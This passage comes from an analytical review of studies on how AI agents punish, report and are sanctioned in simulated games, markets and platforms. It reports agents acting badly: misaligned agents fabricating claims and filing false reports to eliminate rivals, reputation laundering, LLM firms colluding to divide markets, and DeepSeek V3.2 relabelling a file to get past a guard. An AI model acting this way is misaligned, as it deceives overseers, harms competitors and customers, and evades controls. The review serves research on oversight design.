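Papers in this field often say that norms or cooperation "emerged". How much emerged depends on what the designers built in:

| Study | What decides which conduct is wrong | Why agents punish |
|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | The researchers' list of taboo berries | The game pays 15 points |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | The group's earlier punishments | A built-in bonus for punishing with the group |
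| Dasgupta and Musolesi | The researchers' definition of just punishment | A payment, a better reputation, or both |
| Tang and colleagues | Harm to the punisher | The formula makes them |

In the classifier norm model, the content of the norm emerged, since nobody told the agents which berry to plant, but their willingness to enforce it did not. Köster and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiment, where they gave agents a large reward for punishing and didn't show that punishment would evolve without it. That reward was worth almost four berries, so agents had no reason to leave punishment to others. Tang and colleagues criticise such rewards as unrealistic, but their own agents can't decline to punish when the formula requires it, so second-order free riding is impossible by design.

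Agents often don't learn to punish without a built-in motive. In the Coin Game, ordinary agents that could punish but had no such motive kept taking each other's coins. A built-in motive can also go wrong. Agents using a version of the classifier norm model ended up punishing every action in the same game, collecting bonuses instead of coins. When everyone punishes everything, each classifier correctly predicts punishment, so the agents keep earning the bonus.

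Agents seem to need similar help to learn norms that aren't enforced by sanctions. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), agents learned to coordinate as people do in a game between pedestrians and vehicles, but only when designers added rewards for qualities such as predictability. Agents rewarded only for the task did poorly.

These experiments are therefore better evidence of what designers can build than of what agents will do unprompted. A company that trains every agent in its warehouse could give them a motive to punish, but a marketplace whose agents come from many developers couldn't, and would have to pay for enforcement or do it itself.

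### Working out an unstated norm

A new agent may also join a group with an unwritten norm. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a newcomer can learn such norms, using 50 arbitrary ones, such as which door to use or how to queue. The newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or similar place, where a red X appears on anyone who breaks the norm. It must then complete new tasks without ever breaking the norm itself.

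Agents trained from scratch on each norm by reinforcement learning over a million steps succeeded in at most 12.7 percent of tests in a familiar layout and 2 percent in a new one. They had apparently learned where to walk rather than the norm itself. Four small language models did even worse in the familiar layout, but the leading models did better. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 percent of tests there and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 percent. The best human attempts at each norm succeeded in 88 percent of tests, a figure that overstates how well a typical person would do.

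The language models learned mostly from their own penalties, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from watching others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that it had to keep its distance from members of another group. It observed other agents break this imaginary rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped the inference only after being punished itself.

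If agents learn so little from one another's penalties, deterrence takes more sanctions, because a newcomer may not comply until the group punishes it. Stating the norm works much better. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose from 44.0 to 90.7 percent.

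## Whether language-model agents punish, and whom

The learning agents in these simulations rarely punished anyone unless their designers gave them a motive. Language models might punish without being given one, as many people do in lab experiments, because they learn from human writing, much of it about fairness, free riders and revenge.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether language-model agents punish each other, using a version of Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's experiment, in which people chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of the two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens on each other. Each token spent either took three tokens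 from its target or gave the target one. Agents saw what had happened in the previous five rounds, but the researchers reshuffled the labels every round, so no agent could track another.

### Rewards and punishments

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per 100 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 166 |
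| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 60 |

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed slightly more than people had. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem before answering, contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions. It usually avoided the group with sanctions, and one of its agents explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". A Llama agent reasoned that a large contribution might influence how the others rewarded or punished it. The models' stated reasons may not be what drove their choices.

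Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understand deterrence. But a low ratio of punishments to rewards can also result from a very large number of rewards. In the group with sanctions, agents that contribute c tokens on average should earn 40 + 0.6c each if nobody punishes. Rewards don't change this average, because one agent receives what another pays. For Llama that gives 51.2 tokens, but its agents earned 46.8. Each punishment token destroys four tokens, so the shortfall implies that Llama agents spent an average of about one token each per round on punishment. By the same calculation, o3-mini at medium effort spent about as much, and GPT-4o spent almost nothing.

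Llama agents therefore did punish, but they stood out for how much they spent on rewards. If the published ratio counts tokens, rewards took up most of their sanctioning budget in every round. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, so a group whose members all reward one another equally ends up where it started. The rewards could thus encourage contributions only by showing approval or by going mainly to those who contributed most.

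Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the models between January and March 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Most results are averages of five runs, but o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini had only one run each. When the researchers changed the game's parameters or presented it as a story, Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected.

### What punishment does to contributions

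People contribute far more to a shared pool when they can punish each other, but several smaller language models contribute less when punishment is available. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open-weight models on a set of games called SILICA. One was a ten-round public goods game in which four agents had 20 tokens each and could spend one token to remove three from another agent.

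In four of the nine models with enough data for a comparison, contributions in the last round were lower when agents could punish, by as much as 10.6 of the 20 tokens. The typical model punished in 97 percent of runs and spent 2.5 tokens per agent per round on it. Contributions tended to fall further in models that spent more on punishment (rank correlation −0.84 across eleven models). Punishment may have discouraged agents from contributing, but agents may also have punished more because contributions were falling.

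Many of these groups also had little free riding to deter. People who can't punish contribute only about 15 percent of their tokens by the last round. But without punishment, seven of the eleven models with complete data ended the game contributing more than they had at the start, and four ended at 97 percent or above, which left little room for the threat of punishment to raise contributions.

Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never punished anyone, and their contributions stayed the same. Without punishment, agents running on Qwen3-8B always contributed everything, and those running on Qwen3-14B apparently always contributed half. If they did the same when they could punish, nobody stood out as a free rider, so the results don't show that leaving punishment alone preserved cooperation.

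Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a similar fall in contributions among Qwen 2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Teo tested six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Last-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower with punishment, whereas people's contributions rose by about 12 tokens.

In these runs the prompt called the penalty a "deduction". Teo also tried three other words for it at four sizes, with the same payoffs:

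| Last-round contribution | No punishment | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Harsher names for the penalty didn't consistently lower contributions, so Teo attributes the fall in contributions to the sanction's cost rather than its name. The name still had a large effect. In the 14-billion-parameter model, calling the penalty "points" instead of "punishment" lowered contributions by almost five tokens, more than twice the effect of adding a "deduction" stage. The 7-billion-parameter model contributed slightly more with a "fee" than with no penalty.

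Sanctions also did badly in a simulated market with a much larger model. In Ng and Shen (2026), *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods and bartered for the other two. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. The prompt told agents that they owed nobody loyalty and should maximise their own utility. Ng and Shen compared eight sets of rules over 200 rounds, adding scripted cheats from round 51 onwards:

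| Rules | Total earned by the average honest agent | First 50 rounds only |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral mediator completes trades for those who use it | 1,556 | 359 |
| A regulator warns, fines and suspends | 1,288 | 318 |
| Agents can only send messages | 1,209 | 318 |
| Agents can pay 1 to take 3 from another agent | 685 | 189 |

Costly sanctions came last of the eight sets of rules, even before the scripted cheats arrived. Ng and Shen argue that agents left the punishing to others, but this second-order free riding can't fully explain the result. If nobody had punished, the market should have done about as well as the one with only messages. The additional loss must have come from penalties agents imposed, from trades they no longer made, or from chance, which can't be ruled out because each set of rules was run only once.

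The regulator, which Ng and Shen adapted from the governance graph in *Institutional AI*, raised its fines from 2 to 4 to 6 before suspending an agent. It did slightly better than the market with only messages, but that difference could easily be chance. It beat costly sanctions by a much larger margin, which is some evidence that these agents do better when they don't have to enforce the rules themselves.

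### Whom the models punish

Punishment discourages free riding only if free riders receive more of it than contributors do. Teo estimated how much more punishment an agent received for each additional token it contributed. A positive number means that agents who contributed more tended to receive more punishment.

| Size of model | All rounds | First round | Link between punishment received and punishment given next |
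|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Three of the six models mainly punished high contributors. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors, and its group still contributed no more than it did without punishment.

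Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found that antisocial punishment among people in 16 cities was partly revenge. Punishment by the agents doesn't look like revenge. The correlation in the last column is close to zero at every model size, so agents that had just lost tokens were no more likely to punish in the next round. In the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, the bias against contributors was also present in the first round, before anyone had a reason for revenge. Teo suggests that agents react to whichever contributor is most conspicuous, but that doesn't fit the 7-billion-parameter model, whose agents targeted low contributors in the first round and high contributors over the whole game.

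A simpler possibility is that small models confuse the numbers. The prompt lists what each member contributed, for example 14, 8 and 11, and then asks for a number between 0 and 10 for each member. A weak model may give larger numbers to members who contributed more, without treating the number as a penalty. Researchers could test this by listing how much each member kept instead of how much they contributed.

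Punishing contributors makes contributing less attractive, which could explain part of the fall in contributions. Something else must also have lowered them, because the biggest fall, 2.32 tokens, was in the 3-billion-parameter model, which punished high and low contributors about equally.

Teo treats the targeting results as a secondary observation, partly because they changed considerably with the wording of the penalty. The study may also undercount punishment, because a program extracted the numbers from the agents' free-text replies and counted any reply it couldn't read as no punishment. Teo expects this to have little effect on which agents were punished more, but that holds only if unreadable replies were equally common no matter whom the agent meant to punish.

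Bin Tareaf's version of the ultimatum game provides further evidence that some models punish indiscriminately. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything, so refusing a stingy offer is a costly punishment. Bin Tareaf offered each model between 10 and 50 points. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 refused nearly all the offers, including even splits, while Qwen3-8B accepted every one. A proposer facing any of these three models has little or no reason to be fair, since its offer makes little or no difference to the response.

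None of these models had a reason to harm contributors. Agents with harmful training may harm them deliberately, as the false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulation show.

### Penalties that agents vote for

In the experiments above, researchers decided that members would punish each other directly. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let agents write their own rules. Six agents running on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game, a trading game or a game of gathering resources on a grid. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two rules, and a majority vote decided which to adopt.

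No group in the 30 runs adopted a rule asking members to pay to punish one another. In 29 of the runs, by a keyword count, the final rules included an administrative penalty, such as a smaller share of resources for members who contributed too little. Many of these rules resemble workplace disciplinary policies. One trading group, for example, adopted warnings, a performance improvement plan and eventual elimination. Rules in 27 runs also included a minimum contribution.

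The figure of 30 somewhat overstates the evidence. Only the ten public goods runs had a specific action for punishing another player, at the usual rate of one token spent to remove three of the target's. The trading game had no such action, and an agent on the grid could punish only by attacking or stealing.

Nearly every self-governing group adopted sanctions against its own members, although Niranjani and colleagues suggest that such groups are reluctant to impose them. The groups did avoid making individual members pay for enforcement, as many people do when an experiment includes a fund that punishes on everyone's behalf. But those people could pay for an actual enforcer, whereas the agents' rules assumed that a central system would apply the penalties, and no such system existed. Agents read the rules and decided for themselves whether to comply.

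The agents also seem to have had little interest in punishing even without a vote. An overseer removed the poorest player of the public goods game every ten rounds, so a player could sometimes avoid elimination by spending one token to take three from a close rival. Yet agents spent no tokens on punishment in any run. Agents using the same model did attack and steal on the grid, about 2.7 times per run in groups without rules.

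Niranjani and colleagues compared the voted rules with rules from an automated search, in which a language model repeatedly revised a set of rules and kept the versions that scored best. For the public goods game, the search arrived at three rules: contribute all 10 tokens every round, spend one token to punish anyone who gave less, and announce that you will contribute. The researchers then changed the pool's multiplier without changing these rules. The score depends mainly on wealth, and about 0.6 is the maximum:

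| Multiplier | No rules | Rules that agents voted for | Rules found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The searched rules did best at 1.5, the multiplier the search had optimised them for, and worst at 0.75. At 0.75, if everyone puts in 10 tokens, each gets back only 7.5, so contributing destroys wealth. Agents that voted on their rules knew the multiplier and could adapt, while the others kept contributing because their rules required it. This is a small example of a group obeying a bad norm, though the norm had been good until conditions changed.

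Agents under the searched rules also spent nothing on punishment, although Niranjani and colleagues largely credit punishment for those rules' success at 1.5. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the agents may have just followed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens. Running the same rules without the punishment clause would distinguish these explanations.

### Making amends after a defection

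A group needs less punishment if offenders repair the damage themselves. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied this in four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. They told two copies of a model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and gave a reason. After seeing each other's apologies, both chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The researchers collected 8,640 games between August and October 2026.

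In some games, agents could offer compensation. Scores are penalties, so lower is better. If one agent defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 0 and the victim gets 10. A defector that offers 5 takes on half of the victim's penalty, leaving both with 5. This resembles the penance in Farrell and Maskin's theory, where the offender accepts a loss that benefits the victim.

When only one agent had defected, an apology with compensation from GPT-5.5 or Gemini led to mutual cooperation in the next round, but one from Claude or Mistral did not. Apologies without payment were even harder to interpret. Claude apologised after rounds in which both agents had cooperated. Mistral apologised after being exploited, then defected even when its opponent cooperated.

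A platform that reinstates agents when they apologise would therefore learn little about how they will behave. For some models, compensating the victim is better evidence of future behaviour, and it helps the victim even if the agent reoffends. But the safest condition for lifting a penalty is a period of good conduct.

These results come from a rather artificial situation. The agents apologised for choices that the researchers had assigned to them. Compensation had no effect on payoffs in the next round, which was the last. Because both players were copies of one model, the study can't show, for example, whether compensation from GPT-5.5 would win Claude over. Ufeoshi and colleagues also gave agents no way to punish a defector except by defecting in return.

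### Warnings and attacks outside the laboratory

Observations of agents on the open internet are rarer. The most encouraging are the warning replies that Manik and Wang found on Moltbook, since nobody had set up an experiment inviting agents to enforce norms. A later study of the same network, *Form Without Function*, found that the agents reproduced the form of social interaction but not its function.

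The two findings are compatible. A model that has seen thousands of similar replies on human forums can easily write a warning, whether or not the warning changes what anyone does. The model also gives up almost nothing by writing one, so even a genuine warning doesn't show that agents will make sacrifices to uphold a norm.

The agent MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh imposed a loss on him, although he had followed his project's rules. The agent may not have acted alone. One incident can't show how often agents punish or whether they usually choose the wrong target.

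### Possible explanations

The wording of prompts probably explains much of the disagreement between experiments. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its rate by 99 points. Across the repeated games, presenting the same information differently changed behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changing what agents were told did so in 56 of 111. Ng and Shen's instruction to be self-interested may therefore have shaped their market as much as the rules did. But wording can't easily explain why contributions in Teo's experiment were lower than without punishment in fifteen of the sixteen combinations of model and word.

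Another possible explanation is that developers train models to be helpful and polite, which could lead them to prefer rewards to punishments, propose mentoring schemes and apologise when they have done nothing wrong. Teo found that instruction-tuned models, which have this kind of training, began with higher contributions than untuned versions. However, the small models in SILICA punished in nearly every run, and GPT-OSS-120B attacked and stole on the grid. A more direct test would compare how often tuned and untuned versions of a model punish. Teo ran both versions without punishment, but reported contributions with punishment only for tuned models.

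Models might also be imitating experiments they have read about, though badly. The best-known result about punishment in public goods games is that it raises contributions, and these models produced the opposite. A model's ability to recognise a game also did not predict how it played.

However, Qwen3-32B showed signs of memorisation. In a second version of the ultimatum game, Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points for refusing, so they should have refused any lower offer. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. People in the ordinary game tend to refuse offers below about a third, and Qwen3-32B apparently applied that threshold where it made no sense. This suggests that models can learn parts of human behaviour without learning the reasons for it.

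The best explanation for why the models' punishment was so ineffective is that many of them were small. Punishment works only on players who adjust to consequences, and small models adjust very little. Teo told agents how much the others would contribute and asked how much they would contribute themselves. People typically add 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each additional token the others contribute. The 1.5-billion-parameter model added at most 0.23, and the 7-billion-parameter model at most 0.34. The 32-billion-parameter model added between 0.47 and 0.70, close to the human range, and was also the one that aimed its punishment at low contributors.

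Size doesn't explain the results from larger models. DeepSeek-V3 has hundreds of billions of parameters, yet it gave twenty rewards for every punishment in one experiment and did worst with costly sanctions in another. Agreeableness and wording seem more plausible explanations for these models, but nobody has varied both in the same experiment to separate their effects.

### Open questions about frontier models

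Frontier models, the most capable ones available, may behave quite differently, and Bin Tareaf declines to draw conclusions about them. Among the studies above, Ufeoshi and colleagues tested the most recent commercial models, but only on apologies and cooperation. Their results don't show whether such models would pay to punish a free rider, pick the right target, or contribute more if others could punish them.

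More capable models could respond better to punishment but be less willing to punish. Teo's models didn't defect in the last round even when the prompt identified it as the last, but Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models did. A model that can work out that no rounds follow the last one can also work out that it gains nothing by punishing then. o1-mini's free riding also suggests that more capable models may be less willing to punish, though a model that free-rides when it can get away with it may comply once a penalty is likely, as selfish human participants do.

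It is also unclear how models from different developers would treat each other. Apart from the scripted cheats in Ng and Shen's market, all these experiments used groups of copies of the same model. Copies tend to contribute similar amounts and make similar mistakes, so they may rarely encounter the free riders that punishment is meant for. On a real platform, a model that contributes a lot might encounter one that reasons its way to contributing nothing, and each might interpret the other's penalties differently.

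Finally, the tokens in these games belonged to nobody, whereas an agent that spends its principal's money to punish a stranger has to justify the expense to someone who may not benefit. A more realistic test would give agents from several developers a real budget and instructions from a principal, let them meet repeatedly, and record how much each spends on punishing, whom it targets and whether the target changes its behaviour.

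## Sanctioning rules that resist abuse by the agents they govern

Agents that won't give up their own resources to punish one another may still report one another, since reporting takes almost none. But if the two agents compete, the reporting agent gains from the penalty even if the report is false. Ye and Steinhardt examined how competing agents use a reporting system and then compared five rules for handling the reports.

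### Three settings with good and bad agents

Each simulation lasts up to 15 rounds. In the advertising setting, 16 to 64 agents each promote a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. In the chatbot setting, pairs of agents answer requests, five simulated users choose the better answer, and a leaderboard shows who is winning. In the fishing setting, 4 to 20 agents each take up to 100 fish per round from a shared lake. The norms come from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. Agents can also report any other agent, giving a written reason.

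Ye and Steinhardt made half of each population misaligned by training copies of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, on bad advice and insecure code. Models trained on such narrow material often misbehave in unrelated tasks. The compliant copies were trained the same way on good advice and secure code, so additional training alone can't explain a difference between the halves. Neither half was trained on anything related to reports.

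The misaligned agents invented product claims and customer endorsements, even though their prompts stated the norms. In the advertising and chatbot settings, a much larger share of their reports was false. Only misaligned agents wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor, and a few threatened rivals or tried to recruit other agents to file reports. In the advertising setting, increasing the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led to more false reports. Adding competitors made no clear difference. The same pattern appeared with agents built on GPT-OSS-120B.

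The chatbot prompt may have suggested the tactic. One sentence in it instructed every agent to think about both how to improve its leaderboard position and whether its last opponent deserved a report. But compliant agents received the same instruction and seldom filed false reports, and the advertising prompt had no such hint. Some of the "false" reports were probably true, because the language model that labelled violations missed some that a more expensive check found.

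In the fishing setting, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. An advertiser gains by removing any competitor, honest or not, but a fisher gains most by removing whoever takes the most fish. The lake regrows by at most 225 fish per round, so twenty agents can take only about 11 each without shrinking the stock. Removing an agent that takes 100 fish saves about nine times as many as removing one that takes 11. The heaviest fishers are also the ones violating the norm of sustainable fishing, so self-interested agents usually report actual violators.

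This is probably not the whole explanation, since removing a moderate fisher also leaves more for the rest, and reports were free. Visibility may have helped, because every fisher sees what all the others caught, whereas an advertiser sees only the most popular posts.

The setting also doesn't restrain every kind of bad agent. In other runs, Ye and Steinhardt created bad agents with prompts instead of training. Fishing agents told to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most of the population was gone within three rounds.

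### Five rules for handling reports

The simplest rule, removing any agent that someone reports, is the one that removed compliant agents nearly as fast as offenders.

An obvious improvement is to verify each report before acting on it. A very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the norms, the reporter's reason and the target's last three rounds of activity, and the platform removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. This stops many fabricated reports, but the platform pays for every check, and a false accuser loses nothing and can try again next round. If the model wrongly confirms one false report in ten, an agent that files 20 of them removes two compliant competitors on average.

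A harsher rule removes the accuser when the verifier rejects a report. This ends repeated false reporting, but it also removes honest agents when they or the verifier make a mistake. If an honest agent files one report per round and each report has a 5 percent chance of being rejected, the agent has a 54 percent chance of being removed within 15 rounds. An agent that never reports anyone avoids this risk, so the rule rewards second-order free riding.

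Weighting reports by reputation avoids removing agents for honest mistakes. Every agent starts with a reputation of 0.67, which rises when the verifier confirms its reports and falls when it rejects them. Each report adds the sender's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the platform calls the verifier only when that score reaches 0.67. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but a report from an agent with a poor record needs support from other reports against the same target, so that agent's false reports give the verifier fewer chances to make a mistake. However, an agent can still build a good reputation with accurate reports and then use it to get false ones checked, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering.

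The last rule penalizes laundering by making accusers lose more reputation with each false report. It applies the idea behind Ostrom's graduated sanctions to them.

### How the reputation formulas work

Let v be the number of an agent's reports that the verifier has confirmed, and f the number it has rejected. With equal weights, reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

as if every agent arrived having already filed two valid reports and one false one. If false reports count threefold, the formula becomes

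(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f)

With escalation, the first false report counts 3, the second 6, the third 9 and so on:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

An agent with four valid reports and two false ones has a reputation of 6/9, or 0.67, under equal weights, the same as when it started. Its reputation falls to 6/13, or 0.46, if false reports count threefold, and to 6/16, or 0.375, with escalation.

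The next table gives the number of valid reports an agent needs to keep its reputation at 0.67, so that a single report from it still triggers a check:

| False reports | Equal weights | Threefold weight | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

An agent that files 300 reports can therefore include 100 false ones under equal weights, 42 with threefold weight, and only 9 with escalation.

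These calculations assume that the agent acts alone. Two agents with reputations of 0.375 each can trigger a check by reporting the same target, because their reputations add to 0.75. An agent could also easily make valid reports by denouncing accomplices that break the norms on purpose, or recover its starting reputation by returning under a new name.

Escalation also harms honest agents in the long run. Suppose an agent reports in good faith and is right nine times out of ten. After 100 reports, its reputation is 0.75 with threefold weight but only 0.36 and still falling with escalation. Ye and Steinhardt prove that reputation tends to zero for any agent that files a constant share of false reports, however small. They present this as protection against laundering, but the formula penalizes careful agents that sometimes err just as it penalizes launderers. The problem hardly arises in 15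 rounds, but a permanent platform would need to let old mistakes expire.

### How the five rules performed

Ye and Steinhardt tested each rule in 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. The bad agents were either the specially trained ones or agents given one of three prompts, ranging from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to weaponise reports. A rule's score compares how fast it removes violators with how fast it removes compliant agents. Random removal scores 1, and a rule that always removed violators at twice the rate it removed compliant agents would score 2.

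| Rule | Advertising | Chatbot | Fishing | Lowest score in all 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Verify first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Remove false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Weight by reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Escalate for repeated false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The three middle columns are for the specially trained agents. Escalation came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and missed second place by 0.01 in the other. It never did worse than 1.77, whereas each of the first three rules did worse than random removal at least once.

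Removing false accusers won in five combinations and escalation in four. All five involved agents prompted to abuse the reporting system, which filed so many false reports that the rule caught them quickly. When agents in the chatbot setting were explicitly instructed to abuse reports, removal scored 6.83 and escalation 1.83. A platform should prefer removal, the harsher rule, if it knows it faces such attackers, and otherwise escalation, as Ye and Steinhardt recommend.

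Small differences in these scores mean little. The escalating rule scored 2.76 in the advertising setting with eight runs per combination, but 3.40 in a separate test with four. The evidence for an advantage over unweighted reports is much stronger than the evidence that escalation improves on plain reputation weighting.

The improvement came mainly because the reputation rules ignored bad reporters, and probably not because they deterred false reports. Each agent could see who had been banned, but not who had reported the banned agents or whether the verifier had accepted its own reports, so a false accuser had no direct way to learn that its reputation was falling.

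Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their settings are simplified and that real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad. Their experiments also don't cover attacks on the verifier, such as posts written to mislead it. They varied only how the platform weighs reports, and kept voluntary reporting and permanent removal throughout. Suspending an agent or limiting how often it can post would do less harm when the verifier is wrong, but would be a weaker deterrent.

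### A public schedule of violations and penalties

A platform can avoid false reports by recording the relevant conduct itself. In the market experiment in *Institutional AI*, software looks for collusion in the sales figures, and no agent can accuse another. The software then applies the penalties listed in the governance graph, the public document described earlier.

Two firms, each run by a language model, decide every round how much to make of each of two products. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The harmful outcome is market division, in which each firm specialises in the product it makes more cheaply and leaves the other to its rival.

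The experiment replicates an earlier one in which the price starts at 100 and falls by 0.5 for each unit sold. A firm pays 40 per unit to make one product and 50 to make the other. When two firms compete, each earns about 1,444 per round and both products sell for about 63. If they divide the market, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800 per round, about 356 more, at its customers' expense.

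The software checks whether the firms change their output together, whether their quantities become rigidly alike, whether one firm dominates a product, and whether a firm specialises. Evidence of collusion moves a firm through a series of penalties:

| Status | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice | Expires if the evidence doesn't persist |
| Fined | 35, then 75, then 100 percent of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Clean rounds, or credits that lower the fine |
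| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires |

A firm earns a credit after two consecutive clean rounds.

The deterrence condition from the public goods game also applies here. A fine of 35 percent takes 630 from a profit of 1,800, so it outweighs the gain of 356 if the software imposes it in at least 56 percent of the rounds in which the firm colludes. A fine of 75 percent needs to be imposed in only 26 percent of those rounds. But under a 100 percent fine, a firm can't increase what it keeps that round by changing its output, so only the prospect of returning to good standing gives it a reason to compete.

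A companion paper on the theory, also called *Institutional AI*, gives three reasons for putting the rules outside the model: training may leave a model with goals its developer didn't intend, the model may ignore written rules that conflict with its goals, and agents that behave well separately may still drift into collusion.

### Enforcement compared with a written prohibition

The market experiment compared three conditions: no rules, a written prohibition on collusion in each firm's prompt, and the governance graph. Each run had two firms, using either the same model or two different models from among GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers ran each of the six possible pairings 15 times per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition. They rated collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing market concentration and specialisation with their competitive levels.

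| | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the average rating in all six combinations. The prohibition lowered the rating from 3.20 to 2.40 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

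The threat of penalties alone was not enough to deter the firms. The software penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. Fines therefore account for part of the fall in profit. Even if each fine had reduced profit by 1,800, fines would explain only about 8,500 of the 13,000 lost per run, so the firms probably competed harder too.

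It is less clear that the penalties caused the improvement. Under the governance graph, each firm received a notice every round with its current status and advice to diversify its products. The prohibition was a fixed text that mentioned possible monitoring but gave no feedback. Sending the same notices without charging fines would show how much of the effect came from advice. The researchers also chose the fines and credits after trial runs but used only one wording of the prohibition.

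The software and the collusion rating also rely on largely the same measures, and a firm could learn to satisfy them while keeping prices high. For example, a firm needs a concentration score of 0.65 or less to obtain relief, and a product meets that condition even when one firm sells 77 percent of it. *Institutional AI* lists gaming of its fixed thresholds as a limitation, along with its narrow, two-firm market.

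A written rule can work much better than this prohibition did. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested agents that needed work done on a confidential file. They could use a specialist inside their organisation or a better one outside it, but sending the file outside required approval. Without a written rule, they broke the restriction in 46 of 384 runs. A short rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed one to zero. The detailed rule explained, among other things, that converting or relabelling a file doesn't lift the restriction.

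Agents gave up less by complying in that experiment. An agent that obtained approval could still use the outside specialist and earn 9 points instead of 10, while a firm in the market gives up about a fifth of its profit by competing. The file rule also forbids one recognisable act, whereas market division is a pattern that builds up over many rounds, and a firm can fall into it by repeating whatever has earned the most.

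Abdullah X also compared two automatic guards. One checked the file's current label and let through 22 violations, all in cases where an agent could change the label without changing what the file's owner had permitted. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of them. In one run, it recognised that the policy blocked the outside route, relabelled the file, and then sent it. The other guard checked the original permission and let no violations through. It blocked forbidden actions in 51 runs, and the agents still finished the task properly in 44 of these. An enforcer therefore depends on reliable records, and the market software is fairly safe in this respect because firms can't alter their recorded sales.

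### Who judges, who pays and how errors are corrected

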